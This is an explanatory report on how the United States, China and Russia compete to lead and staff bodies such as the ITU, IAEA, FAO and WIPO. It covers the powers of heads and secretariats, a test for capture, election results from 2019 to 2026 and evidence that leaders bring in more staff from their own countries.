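# Great-power contests over who leads and staffs international technical bodies, and what they imply for a body that approves AI compute use

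## What do the head and staff of an international technical body control?

Governments set up international technical bodies to do specialised work that no country can do alone. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency in Geneva, allocates radio spectrum, registers satellite orbits and publishes telecommunication standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, promotes civil nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to military use. Each has a head, a permanent staff and member governments, which compete to fill the top posts and staff jobs with their own nationals. In 2022, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, beat Rashid Ismailov, a Russian, in the election to succeed the ITU's Chinese secretary-general.

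How much such a win matters depends on what the post controls, which varies a great deal from one body to another. The post's powers would also matter in a body that approves uses of AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. No such body exists yet, but it would need a head and staff.

### The parts of the body

Member governments set policy, approve the budget and choose the head through the body's governing organs. The ITU constitution makes the Plenipotentiary Conference the supreme organ. It meets every four years, and each member state has one vote. A Council acts for it between meetings. According to ITU's election guide, ITU has 194 member states and the Council has 48, with a fixed number of Council seats for each region. The IAEA has a General Conference of all members, which meets every year, and a smaller Board of Governors. Under the IAEA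 statute, the outgoing Board fills some seats by designating the states most advanced in atomic technology, and the General Conference elects the rest.

The executive head (secretary-general at the ITU, director general at the IAEA) runs the secretariat, the permanent paid staff. Tarasov and Achamkulangare, inspectors in the UN system's own oversight office, the Joint Inspection Unit, counted fewer than 800 regular staff at the ITU in *Review of Management and Administration in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU)* (2016). The IAEA has some 2,560 employees from over 125 countries, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat* (2021), a profile by the nuclear-security non-profit NTI.

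Most people on the technical committees work for outside organisations. At the ITU, experts from national administrations and industry draft the standards in committees called study groups. By 2016, more than 700 private firms and other entities had joined the ITU's sectors. The ITU constitution allows the full members among them to provide chairs and take part in adopting recommendations. The secretariat organises the study groups' work and handles their documents but does not write the standards.

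### What the staff decide while governments hold the votes

The ITU's elected officials may speak in the Council but may not vote there, and the Council can meet without them. Their influence comes earlier, when documents are prepared for meetings. By Tarasov and Achamkulangare's count, delegates to the 2012 World Radiocommunication Conference, which revises the treaty rules on spectrum, faced 1,615 documents totalling 9,604 pages over 20 meeting days. A small delegation can hardly read all that, so it has to rely on whoever summarises it. In the *Convention of the International Telecommunication Union*, the treaty that sets out the constitution's working rules, governments gave this job to the director of the radio bureau, who collects members' comments and submits a consolidated report to the conference, which may include proposals for new regulation.

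The ITU secretary-general also drafts a report recommending future policy and strategy, an annual report on the Union's activities, and the two-year budget. Members can rewrite any of these, but to change a sentence they have to notice it and then find a majority. Governments seem to have recognized this problem with the budget, because they require the secretary-general to submit two versions, one with zero growth in the unit used to calculate members' dues. At the IAEA, the director general prepares the first budget estimates, and the Board works from those.

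Officials' power over agendas varies by conference and tends to be smallest where governments have the most at stake. The director of the ITU's development bureau drafts the agenda for development conferences, which the Council then approves with the agreement of a majority of members. Governments have more control over the agendas of radio conferences, whose results bind states. The previous conference recommends the items, the general scope should be set four to six years ahead, and the Council decides the final list with the agreement of a majority of members.

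Some staff work is closer to judging cases than to drafting documents. When a country wants international recognition for a frequency or a satellite orbit, the ITU's radio bureau examines the filing, publishes a finding and enters the assignment in a master register. The bureau also drafts the rules of procedure that it applies, including the calculation methods. The Radio Regulations Board, a separate panel of 12 part-time members, approves those rules after governments comment on them. The board also hears appeals against the bureau's decisions, although the bureau's director is the board's executive secretary.

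The head and staff also have some control over what reaches governments, and when. IAEA inspectors who find a breach report it to the director general, who under the statute must "thereupon transmit" the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, it tells all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The statute leaves almost no discretion once a report exists, but much more while inspectors and their superiors judge whether an anomaly amounts to a breach and whether they are sure enough to report it. Under the IAEA's *The Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (1975), secretariat papers go out only on the director general's responsibility. Even the unit that services the Board's meetings reported to the director general in 2017, according to the IAEA's list *Offices Reporting to the Director General*.

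Heads also control hiring. The IAEA's director general appoints the staff and, under the 1975 regulations, may take specialists on secondment or engage consultants for a single task. This power is less visible than drafting, but its effects last longer, since a consultant's assessment or a section chief's habits can remain after the head who brought them in leaves.

### Five heads at the ITU

The ITU's secretary-general is less powerful than a chief executive. The Plenipotentiary Conference elects the secretary-general, a deputy, and the directors of the three bureaux, which cover radiocommunication, standardization and development. The directors therefore owe their jobs to the member states, not to the secretary-general. Each bureau serves as the secretariat of its own sector. The secretary-general directs the General Secretariat, which handles administration, finance, legal advice and conference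 services.

ITU's five top elected officials must come from five different countries. In 2022 four of the posts went to nationals of the United States, Lithuania, Uruguay and Japan, according to ITU's *选举* (Elections) page. Members of the Radio Regulations Board also cannot share the nationality of the radio bureau's director, so nationals of one country cannot both run the bureau that makes a finding and sit on the board that reviews it.

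The five meet as a Coordination Committee. The secretary-general chairs it, and it tries to reach decisions unanimously. If a majority is against the chair, the chair may act alone only in exceptional circumstances, when the matter is too urgent to wait for the next Council session, and must promptly explain the decision in writing to the Council's members.

Tarasov and Achamkulangare called this arrangement "federal", in contrast to the "unitary" model usual in the UN system, and criticised it for risking delay, duplicated work and tension between the sectors. The elected officials they interviewed defended it as a source of checks and balances that also suits each sector's different technical needs. The Joint Inspection Unit had pressed for a more unitary structure in 2001, without success, and by 2016 the inspectors found little support among members for trying again. The inspectors were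 judging management, but the design looks better to a government that fears a rival's candidate, because a secretary-general who wanted to bias a spectrum finding would have to get past a director whom the members elected separately.

The ITU's secretary-general still has some power over the bureaus. Directors choose their bureau's staff, but the secretary-general makes the final decision on hiring and dismissal. The secretary-general can also move staff temporarily between posts after consulting the directors, assembles the consolidated budget, and acts as secretary to the Council. Anthony Rutkowski, a telecommunications consultant who calls himself the ITU's de facto historian, gave a similar account in a 2022 CircleID blog post, *ITU Secretary-General Elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin*. He described the Union as a federation of four largely autonomous bodies, and wrote that the secretary-general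 runs only one of them but can still coordinate the whole and direct resources. He was writing as an admirer of the new head, but the treaty texts support both points.

The IAEA centralises control of its staff in one director general, whom the Board appoints with the General Conference's approval. The director general is responsible for appointing and organising the entire staff and for how it functions. No department head is separately elected, so the checks on the director general come from the Board's authority over the post.

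### The oath, and why governments still want their people inside

In law, a staff member's nationality should not matter. Every IAEA official swears or affirms to serve only the agency's interests and not to seek or accept instructions from any government. The director general takes a nearly identical oath, set out in IAEA's *Oath of Office*, and under the 1975 regulations must do so aloud at a public meeting of the General Conference. The same regulations bar staff from passing unpublished information to any government without authorisation, even after they leave, and from accepting a government's honours or gifts without the director general's approval. ITU officials are also barred from seeking or accepting government instructions, and may not have a financial interest in any telecommunications enterprise.

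In both treaties, governments promised in turn to respect the international character of the staff's duties and not to try to influence them. The staff's promise is easier to enforce. An IAEA director general can dismiss an official whose conduct falls short of the required standard of integrity, after a special advisory board has considered the case. Under the statute, a government that pressures an official can have its membership rights suspended, but only for persistent violations, on the Board's recommendation and by a two-thirds vote of the General Conference.

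The oath also leaves a gap, because it forbids taking instructions, but an official who has absorbed the home ministry's view of the world over twenty years doesn't need any. The 1975 regulations leave room for this, since they require staff to show reserve and tact but not to give up their national sentiments.

Officials' careers also tie them to their home governments. Only a member state can nominate a candidate for one of the ITU's five elected posts, and the candidate must be its own national. An official can serve up to two terms in the same post and can run for a different one, as Bogdan-Martin did when she moved up from head of the development bureau. Each re-election or move requires a new nomination, so a first-term director has a reason to stay on good terms with the home government even without instructions from it. The ITU constitution also asks governments to refrain "as far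 as possible" from recalling their elected nationals mid-term, which implies that recall is possible. Secondment creates a similar but looser tie at the IAEA, since a seconded specialist has an employer at home to go back to.

States compete for these posts to gain influence, information and prestige. A national in the right job might shape a draft or a hiring decision. Even one who keeps the oath to the letter learns how the body works and can later explain it to colleagues at home without disclosing confidential papers. The top posts also bring prestige, because the vote shows publicly how many governments back a candidate. A government gains that prestige just by winning, whereas influence and information depend on what the official does afterwards, which the oath is meant to constrain.

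### Capture, and a test for it

Capture occurs when a state or bloc gets a body to decide, report or delay in ways that depart from its mandate and its members' collective instructions. This narrower definition is more useful than the loose sense of the word, which people often apply when a body did something they disliked while a rival's national was in charge.

The phrase about collective instructions excludes ordinary politics from what counts as capture. In an interview with Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, former IAEA official Tariq Rauf stressed that the director general is also a staff member working under the Board's authority, and that the member states fund the agency and give the instructions. A director general who carries out a Board resolution has done the job, even if one bloc pushed it through and the losing side objects. A bloc that wins every vote could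 be said to have captured the Board itself. That is a real worry, but it concerns power that the rules openly grant, and including it would make every lost vote a case of capture.

The definition of capture should include delay, because holding back a report can serve a state as well as rewriting it can. A claim of delay can be tested only where the rules give a standard to measure it against. A requirement to "thereupon transmit" an inspector's report provides one, so a gap of months before the Board received the report would need explaining. An instruction to promote cooperation does not, and a claim of capture under a mandate that vague may never be settled.

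Even with a definition, three different claims tend to run together, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Post: a national of the state holds a position, and that position controls the matter in dispute.
2. Conduct: that person favoured home, in a way that the rules of the office and the treatment of similar cases do not explain.
3. Outcome: the body decided, reported or delayed differently as a result, against its mandate and its members' instructions.

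Suppose the director of the ITU's radio bureau comes from country A, and the bureau issues a favourable finding on a satellite filing by country A. It is easy to establish who holds the post, and the director, unlike the secretary-general, does control findings. It is harder to establish whether the director's conduct favoured country A. An investigator would have to check whether the bureau used the calculation methods in the published rules of procedure, and whether comparable filings from other countries fared the same. The outcome depends partly on whether another government appeals to the Radio Regulations Board, whose members must stay out of decisions directly concerning their own administration. If the Board reverses the finding, country A gained at most some time from having a friendly director.

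Commentary on elections tends to skip the question of whether a candidate's aims would change the body's decisions. Rutkowski's post described Ismailov as seeking to carry out a divisive political agenda at the ITU. If that was right, it was evidence of how Ismailov would probably have acted, but it did not show that the ITU's decisions would have changed. By Rutkowski's own description, the office Ismailov sought runs one of the four bodies in the ITU federation.

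A state that pays a large share of a body's budget, or supplies information that inspectors cannot get elsewhere, might also change what the body reports even if its director general comes from another country. Finding no national of that state in the post therefore does not rule out such influence, and an investigator still has to work backwards from the outcome.

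## How have the United States, China and Russia competed for the top posts?

Four elections between 2019 and 2026 tested how much support the United States, China and Russia could raise for a chosen candidate. In two of them, a Chinese candidate ran against one backed by the United States. These were at the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the UN's food and farming agency in Rome, and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which runs international filing systems for patents and trademarks from Geneva. The other two were at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). In 2022 an American ran against a Russian for secretary-general, though commentators often describe the race as a US–China contest. The Chinese national involved, Houlin Zhao, was the outgoing secretary-general. In 2026 the American incumbent ran unopposed.

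| Election | Candidates and their backers | Votes | Who voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAO, June 2019 | Qu Dongyu (China); Catherine Geslain-Lanéelle (France; backer: European Union); Davit Kirvalidze (Georgia; backer: United States) | Qu 108, Geslain-Lanéelle 71, Kirvalidze 12 | The full membership |
| WIPO, March 2020 | Daren Tang (Singapore; backer: United States); Wang Binying (China) | Tang 55, Wang 28 | A committee of 83 states |
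| ITU, September 2022 | Doreen Bogdan-Martin (United States); Rashid Ismailov (Russia) | Bogdan-Martin 139, Ismailov 25 | The full membership |
| ITU, November 2026 | Doreen Bogdan-Martin (United States), unopposed | 164 of 173 votes cast | The full membership |

### China wins at the FAO and loses at WIPO

Qu, China's vice-minister of agriculture, won the FAO post in the first round, and the split among his opponents did not by itself decide the election. Geslain-Lanéelle and Kirvalidze took 83 votes between them, so a single candidate who inherited all of those would still have needed 13 of Qu's voters to reach a majority of 96. François Godement, a French specialist on China, thought the European Union would have done better as a united actor (*China and the UN System*, 2020). The count gives his view only limited support, though a united campaign might have won over those 13 voters.

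China's campaign drew accusations that it had bought some countries' support and threatened others. Lam and Fung (2020), two researchers at the University of Hong Kong, wrote in *China already leads 4 of the 15 U.N. specialized agencies* that China forgave Cameroon's debt the month before Cameroon withdrew its own candidate. They also reported US officials' claim that China had threatened to block some of the most important exports of Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay unless they supported Qu.

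The two allegations need different kinds of proof. According to Lam and Fung, the debt relief and the withdrawal both happened, but it is unclear whether China granted the relief in exchange for the withdrawal. China has written off African loans at times when it had no candidate to promote, so the timing is only suggestive. The evidence for the trade threats comes from officials whose government was backing a rival. Even if China made the threats, they may not have changed any votes, because the three countries may have preferred Qu anyway.

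A secret ballot also makes some of these bargains easier to enforce than others. A government can see whether a rival candidate has withdrawn or another country has publicly endorsed its nominee, but it cannot see how a delegate voted unless the delegate provides proof, such as a photograph of the ballot. A sponsor would therefore do better to pay for a withdrawal than for a vote, and the Cameroon allegation is consistent with this. Threats may work even on secret votes, since a small government that depends on one export market might not want to risk its vote becoming known.

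The United States campaigned partly against China itself. In June 2019, according to Lam and Fung, it warned FAO representatives that Chinese-led agencies had shown a bias towards Chinese foreign policy. This gave delegates a reason to reject Qu, the Chinese candidate, but no particular reason to choose the US-backed Georgian over the French candidate, and the Georgian received only 12 votes.

Less than a year later, at WIPO, the American side found a stronger candidate in Tang, who ran Singapore's intellectual property office. His opponent, Wang, was a long-serving WIPO official. The electorate was also different, because WIPO's Coordination Committee, which then had 83 member states, picks one nominee for the full membership to approve. Godement described a loud public contest between Washington and Beijing before the vote and wrote that few people had expected so clear a result. Shortly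 before it, Lam and Fung mentioned reports that China was offering investment and jobs in return for support. If it was, Wang still fell 14 votes short of winning.

Several things could explain why China won one race and lost the other, though two elections are too few to tell which mattered most. China's record mattered more at WIPO, where the United States and the European Union objected that a country with weak protection for intellectual property should not run the agency in charge of it. China was also one of the system's heaviest users, with almost half of the world's patent applications in 2018, which counted in its favour. By then Chinese nationals led four of the UN's 15 specialised agencies, and no other country led more than one. Some governments that had accepted a fourth Chinese head may have been unwilling to accept a fifth. Tang came from a small state with a good reputation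 in the field, which would have made him an easy choice for delegations that wanted to side with neither power.

Countries need a different kind of persuasion to win posts that are filled without a vote. In 2019 China also nominated Andy Tsang, a former Hong Kong police chief, to lead the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appoints the head of that office, and he chose Ghada Waly of Egypt. Around the same time the US State Department created a special envoy to counter what it called the malign influence of China and others in the UN system. Lam and Fung doubted that the envoy would achieve much while the United States was paying its UN dues late and proposing to halve its contribution to the World Health Organization.

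### An American against a Russian at the ITU

The United States had returned to ITU elections only recently. An American was secretary-general from 1960 to 1965, and Americans headed the radio sector from 1966 to 1994. According to National Law Review's *US Regains Elected Leadership Position* (2019), the American candidate for the radio post lost in 1994, and the United States ran nobody for a full-time elected post again until 2018. That year Bogdan-Martin was elected to head the development bureau. She had joined the ITU in 1993, at first on secondment, after four years at the US Department of Commerce, and by 2022 had worked at the ITU for almost three decades. Ismailov was a former Russian deputy minister of communications.

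The press presented the race as a choice between two kinds of internet. In a radio report, McLaughlin (2022) said Bogdan-Martin promoted unfettered access for everyone, while Ismailov wanted countries to have more control over how their citizens connect. Ismailov's own phrase, according to a headline in 6GWorld's *Elections completed for ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board*, was a "human-centric" internet. Much of Bogdan-Martin's programme was managerial. According to 6GWorld's *Doreen Bogdan-Martin Wins ITU Election to Become First Female Secretary-General*, she promised measurable results, changes to the ITU's working methods and a "crisis team" to plan for emergencies like the COVID-19 pandemic.

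The slogans reflected a long dispute over who should run the internet. The United States and its allies favour the "multi-stakeholder" model, in which companies, technical groups, civil society and governments manage it together. Russia and China wanted governments in charge, which made the ITU a natural home for internet governance because governments hold the votes there. Fiona Alexander, a former US official, managed the handover, completed in 2016, in which the United States gave up its contract with ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names and addresses. In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (2026), she credits the handover with weakening the charge that Washington controlled the internet. Her judgement is plausible, though she has an obvious stake in it.

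In a joint statement in June 2021, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping said that Russia and China agreed on internet governance. They wanted all states to have an equal right to help run the global network, and they defended each state's sovereign right to regulate its own national segment. They also called for a larger role for the ITU and stronger representation of both countries in its governing bodies.

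The statement is probably the best reason for treating the 2022 race as a contest with China as well, although China had no candidate. Zhao was finishing his second term and could not stand again, and after the vote he called the result "a new beginning for ITU". Nobody outside the Chinese delegation can confirm how China voted. If it did campaign for Ismailov, it persuaded few of the states that usually support it. A few days later, 135 states voted to give China its own Council seat, and at least 110 of them had not voted for Ismailov.

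The American campaign involved much of the federal government. In Communications Daily's *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU*, Geoffrey Starks, a member of the US telecommunications regulator, called the victory "a team effort" and praised the resources that agencies had put into it. Senior members of the House Commerce Committee had endorsed Bogdan-Martin in May, and the leading Democrat and Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee did so the night before the vote. These endorsements probably did little to sway foreign delegates, but they suggested that American support for her would survive a change of government. That support did continue after the government changed, when Marco Rubio, a Republican secretary of state, nominated her for a second term.

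The vote took place in Bucharest on 29 September 2022 and needed only one round. Industry officials had expected her to win, but not by so much. ITU (2022) recorded 172 states as present and voting, and put the required majority at 83. The ITU leaves blank and invalid ballots out of the calculation, so the majority was just over half of the 164 votes cast for the two candidates. The other eight delegations evidently chose neither.

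Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier, and its results across the conference suggest that the war greatly reduced its support. It lost its Council seat, finishing sixth of seven candidates for the five seats reserved for Eastern Europe and Northern Asia. According to ITU results, it won 73 votes, 61 fewer than the Czech Republic, which took the last seat. Belarus, Russia's ally in the war, came last with 44. Russia's candidate for the Radio Regulations Board, Nikolay Varlamov, won 57 votes and finished fourth in a region with two places.

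Ismailov's defeat is harder to attribute to the war, because Bogdan-Martin would have been a strong candidate against anyone. Anthony Rutkowski, the former ITU official, compared the race with that of 1959, when another American with years of service inside the ITU won while Russia was "a kind of pariah nation". His comparison suggests that both the winner's experience and Russia's isolation mattered. The Council result is better evidence of the war's effect, because it did not depend on Bogdan-Martin's qualities.

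Russia's 73 Council votes don't necessarily show a partial recovery from Ismailov's 25, because voting for Ismailov meant rejecting Bogdan-Martin, while a state could apparently support Russia for the Council along with four other candidates from its region. The seven candidates in that region shared 840 votes, about five for each delegation.

China did better in the same elections, although not comfortably. Its 135 votes were the fewest of the 13 states elected for Asia and Australasia, and 14 more than Jordan, which was not elected. China's candidate for the Radio Regulations Board, Cheng Jianjun, won a place with 123 votes. Rob Frieden, a telecommunications law professor at Penn State, told Communications Daily that the loss of the top post might push China's delegation towards more aggressive tactics at future conferences.

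Candidates from outside the three powers won the other four posts. Tomas Lamanauskas of Lithuania became deputy secretary-general with 105 votes, against 59 for Chaesub Lee of South Korea and 12 for Gisa Fuatai Purcell of Samoa. Seizo Onoe of Japan became director of the standardization bureau with 93 votes, ahead of Bilel Jamoussi of Tunisia (65) and Thomas Zielke of Germany (21). Mario Maniewicz of Uruguay ran unopposed and kept his post as director of the radio bureau.

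The election for director of the ITU's development bureau took three rounds. Four of the six candidates were African, and together they won 113 votes in the first round, 59 of them for Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe. By the third round the other three African candidates had dropped out, and Zavazava beat Stephen Bereaux of the Bahamas 101–63. ITU rules require at least six hours between the announcement of one result and the next ballot, unless the conference decides otherwise, and at least twelve before a fourth ballot between the top two. Delegations can use that time to bargain over a weaker candidate's votes.

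### Why nobody ran against the American in 2026

Members re-elected Bogdan-Martin in Doha on 12 November 2026, again in a single round. Gulf Times' *ITU Secretary-General reelected for second term* (2026) gives 164 of 173 votes cast and a required majority of 83, while the US government gives 164 out of 164. Both are right, because the US figure counts only valid ballots. A required majority of 83 implies 164 or 165 valid ballots, and all of them went to her because she was the only candidate. The other nine delegations cast blank or invalid ballots, the only way to object without staying away. Eight delegations cast such ballots in 2022, when she had an opponent.

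A result like this shows that nobody organised a protest vote, which a coordinated group of states could have done safely in a secret ballot. It reveals little about how enthusiastic the voters were.

Incumbency is probably the main reason no rival stood against Bogdan-Martin. First-term incumbents at the ITU often face no opposition, as with Zhao in 2018, Maniewicz at the radio bureau in 2022 and Onoe at the standardization bureau in 2026. A government with a promising candidate could avoid a difficult contest by waiting until 2030, when Bogdan-Martin reaches the two-term limit. The custom is not binding, though, and Zavazava lost when he sought a second term at the development bureau.

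The United States also moved early. Its nomination, which appears in ITU's *Candidacy for the Post of Secretary-General* (2025), is dated 10 November 2025, the day the ITU invited candidates and eleven months before nominations closed. Any potential rival therefore knew from the first day that the incumbent was running with her government's support.

The governments most likely to oppose her had other priorities. According to the list of candidates in ITU's *Elections*, neither China nor Russia stood for any of the five top posts, though both sought seats on the Council and the Radio Regulations Board. Russia had won only 25 votes for the top job four years earlier and had little reason to try again during the same war. China had held the post for eight years until the end of 2022. European governments might have supported someone else because their relations with the Trump administration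 were strained, but Alexander describes them as cooperating with Washington at the ITU. They also had candidates for two of the three bureaux, and a contest for the top post would have made American support for those candidates less likely, though this is an inference from the list of candidates and no government has announced it.

The American government's reputation does not explain Bogdan-Martin's easy win. In June 2025 the United States had offered to host the 2027 World Radiocommunication Conference, which will revise the spectrum treaty. Rutkowski gave the bid almost no chance. In Communications Daily's *US bid to host WRC27 mostly seen as a long shot* (2025), he called the United States "essentially toxic" in most international venues and its participation in the ITU "almost nil". He thought the best Washington could hope for was that Bogdan-Martin would help keep the conference cordial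 in Shanghai. This is one man's opinion, though he was not hostile to her and had admired her election in 2022. If he was even roughly right, members judged the incumbent separately from the government that nominated her.

American officials have described the post's purpose in terms that would suit any member state. In 2022 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said that supporting Bogdan-Martin reflected a determination to see international organisations "well-run, responsive to their memberships, and accountable for their performances". The 2025 nomination note praised her for improving oversight, developing technical standards and bringing in private partners, and described her aim as secure, affordable and universal connectivity. Both statements are consistent with the rule that the office-holder must not take instructions from a government. Politicians at home were blunter, with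 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the senior Republican on the House Commerce Committee, calling the 2022 vote "a huge moment for American tech leadership".

Bogdan-Martin's programme for a second term focuses on the roughly two billion people who are still offline. She also promises to expand access to compute capacity, although the ITU has no authority over who uses AI chips.

### The other seats in Doha

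The race for deputy secretary-general was much closer than the one for the top post. The candidates were Carlos Baigorri, head of Brazil's telecommunications regulator; Stephen Bereaux of the Bahamas; and Adel Darwish of Bahrain, who had run the ITU's regional office for the Arab states since 2020. According to TeleSemana's *Adel Darwish es elegido secretario general adjunto de la UIT* (2026), Baigorri led Darwish 56–54 in each of the first two rounds. In the third, some of Baigorri's supporters moved to Bereaux, and Baigorri fell to 51 votes while Darwish stayed on 54. Baigorri was out because only the top two went on to the final ballot, which Darwish won with 90 of the 177 votes cast.

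Darwish's steady 54 votes suggest that a bloc agreed on him early and held together, although the ballot was secret, so it is impossible to know whether the same states voted for him each time. A headline in the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk called the results a prominent Arab win. Arab states also won nine of the 48 Council seats.

Europeans won the top posts at two of the bureaux. Eric Fournier of France beat Alexander Kühn of Germany to lead the radiocommunication bureau, and Nele Leosk of Estonia unseated Zavazava at the development bureau, which Alexander called a stunning upset. Onoe kept his post at the standardization bureau. Alexander concludes that democracies now control the ITU's leadership. Their nationals hold four of the five posts, and the fifth is held by a candidate from Bahrain, a monarchy. No African holds a post, although Africa has more votes at the ITU than any other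 region.

China kept its place on both of the bodies it cared about. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that members had re-elected China to the Council, where it has sat since 1972, and Cheng to the Radio Regulations Board, the ITU's appeals panel for radio decisions. Cheng is the Board's vice-chair and, under its working rules, will become chair in 2027, the year Shanghai hosts the radio conference. China will get the chair without having run for any of the ITU's five top posts.

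The United States also won seats on both bodies, including one for Jennifer Warren on the Board, where no American had stood in 2022. The Americas had two seats and put forward two candidates, so she faced no competition. Western Europe also put forward only as many candidates as it had seats. In Asia and Australasia, four people competed for three seats, so Cheng had to beat only one of the others. Governments in a region can settle much of these elections before the conference opens by agreeing on who will stand.

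Russia had no such agreement to rely on, and it tried hard to win back its position. In November 2025 it held a reception in Baku during an ITU development conference. Senior elected ITU officials attended, according to *Reception Held in Support of the Russian Federation's Candidacy* (2025) by the RCC, a telecommunications body of post-Soviet states. In January 2026 the Russian digital ministry sent a formal letter, which the ITU circulated in Chinese as *无线电规则委员会（RRB）委员职位候选人* (2026), "Candidates for Membership of the Radio Regulations Board". In the letter, the ministry argued that Russia's presence on the Council would help the ITU's policies keep up with a changing industry, and it did not mention a distinctive Russian view of the internet in making that case.

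Russia's bid for a Council seat failed. The ITU's announcement, reposted by Business News This Week (2026), lists the same five Council members for Eastern Europe and Northern Asia as in 2022: Azerbaijan, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania. Varlamov also lost again in the Board election, this time to candidates from Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan. The Moscow Times' *Russia Loses UN Telecoms Agency Leadership Vote* (2026) carried a Reuters report in which diplomats described Russia's bid as an attempt to reduce its isolation over the war and gain more control over digital technology. Despite the headline, Russia had not sought any of the leadership posts.

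### What decides such races

Each state has one vote in these elections, so a candidate from a great power depends on governments that have no candidate of their own. Bogdan-Martin needed 83 votes in 2022 and got 139. NATO and the European Union together have fewer than 40 members, so most of her support must have come from elsewhere. That helps explain why she talked so much about connecting poorer countries, which she had worked on for years at the development bureau. The one-vote rule also limits the direct influence of money, because the largest contributor to the ITU's budget has the same vote as the smallest, though states in arrears cannot vote.

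Secret ballots protect those voters from their patrons, at least in part, and make results hard to predict. Few observers expected China to lose so heavily at WIPO, the size of the American win at the ITU in 2022 surprised even people who had expected it, and Leosk's victory surprised Alexander. Public endorsements and allegations of vote-buying are both poor evidence of how delegates voted, since neither a buyer nor an investigator can check. When a win follows an alleged payment, as at the FAO, the payment may or may not have bought any votes.

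A career inside the organisation helps, although less than the ITU's secretary-general race suggests. Bogdan-Martin had spent nearly 30 years at the ITU when she first won, and Darwish was also an ITU official. But Wang had a long career at WIPO and lost by almost two to one, and Zavazava lost as the sitting director. Qu and Tang both came from national governments and won. A long international career may let a government present its national as the organisation's own candidate, which matters most when members distrust the government.

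Commentators mention the sponsoring country's reputation more than any other factor, and the record mainly supports the idea that a bad reputation hurts a candidate. Russia has lost every contested ITU election described here since it invaded Ukraine, while candidates from Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan won from the same region, so members were not rejecting post-Soviet states as a group. China's record on intellectual property probably hurt Wang. There is less evidence that a good reputation helps, and the United States won the ITU's top post in 2026 with a poor one.

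Even Russia seems to be penalized less when posts are less visible. In November 2025 the same development conference in Baku appointed three Russian experts to leadership posts in the development sector's working bodies for 2026–2029. A year later the full membership kept Russia off both the Council and the Board. The RCC, which is hardly neutral, complained in *WTDC-25 Appoints Russian Experts to Key ITU-D Leadership Posts* (2025) that members had challenged Russian candidates for such posts since spring 2022, departing from the usual practice of accepting a region's agreed nominees without objection.

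## Does a country gain when its national leads the body?

Governments put money, favours and diplomatic time into winning these posts. The easiest return to measure is jobs for their nationals, because heads control hiring and the UN system publishes how many people of each nationality work in each agency. Effects on a body's decisions are much harder to detect, because nobody can observe what it would have decided under a different head.

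### More staff from home

The broadest test covers 25 bodies of the UN system, including the ITU, the FAO and the IAEA, from 1996 to 2022. Researchers compared the nationalities of each body's head and deputy heads with the number of professional staff from each country. Professional staff are specialists recruited internationally. The count covers contracts of a year or more and excludes consultants, whom the UN uses in large numbers.

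Rich countries with large diplomatic services tend to have both more heads and more staff, so a simple comparison between countries would mislead. The study therefore used fixed effects, which in practice means comparing each country with itself. This removes whatever stays constant between a country and an agency, such as the advantage of being a founding member, and whatever affected all countries in a given year, such as a budget crisis. The study could then test whether, say, Japan's staff at an agency grew faster after years with a Japanese head or deputy than after years without one. It also controlled for the size of each country's existing staff, its economy, its education levels and several other things that change over time.

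The number of staff from the leader's country grew about 4% a year faster than it otherwise would have. A country with 100 professionals in an agency would have about four more after one year and about 20 more after five. A country with 20 professionals would gain about four in five years. An observer watching a single agency could easily miss that gain, because the number of staff from a given country often rose or fell by 25%, even though average growth was only about 2.3% a year.

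The five-year figure may be too high. It assumes the same boost every year, but in some of the study's estimates the effect shrank after the leader arrived.

Countries gain their first head or deputy in different years, so the basic calculation can go wrong. A country whose national took over in 2005 may be used as a comparison for one whose national took over in 2012, although the first country's staff numbers are still changing because of its own appointment. Staggered difference-in-differences methods avoid this. One version uses only the countries and years without a national at the top to estimate how staff numbers would have developed, then compares that estimate with the actual numbers. Another makes a separate comparison for each wave of appointments and pools the results. Both gave a positive effect. Staff numbers had not been rising unusually fast before the appointments, which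 makes it less likely that a country's growing presence led to its national's appointment.

The design still can't rule out the effect of a government's general drive to expand its presence throughout the UN, in which it campaigns for headships and pushes its graduates to apply for jobs at the same time. Fixed effects do not remove such a drive, because it is neither constant over time nor common to all countries. China is the obvious candidate. *Staffing the United Nations* (Fung and Lam 2021) compares the number of Chinese staff across agencies and finds that it increased faster in those that Chinese nationals headed. A general drive would have raised the numbers everywhere, so this is some evidence that the head matters too. But all the starting numbers were low, and Beijing may have pushed hardest in the agencies where it already expected a friendly reception.

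### How the extra jobs come about

Money is part of the explanation. UN agencies are funded by assessed contributions, which members must pay, and voluntary ones, which donors can often earmark for particular projects. In the 25-agency data, countries with a national at the top gave more voluntary money, and countries that gave more then had more professional staff. Donors often have a say in who works on the projects they fund. The money may also come before the headship, because some governments promise funding while their candidate is still campaigning, which researchers call bringing a "dowry". In that case the money helps to buy both the headship and the jobs.

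The effect looked stronger in agencies that got 40% or less of their budget from assessed contributions, as one would expect for agencies that depend on voluntary money, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A country may also gain through cooperation with the agency its national leads. The researchers measured this by counting events such as joint projects and public thanks in a database of news reports, for the 15 agencies with usable data. Countries with a national in charge had more such events and more staff at the agency. The measure is rough, because a head who visits the home capital makes news whether or not any cooperation follows.

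Neither channel requires the head to break a rule. A head might hire compatriots over better candidates, or more people in the head's country might hear about the agency and apply. The study does not claim that the hiring departed from merit, and its data cannot separate junior staff from section chiefs.

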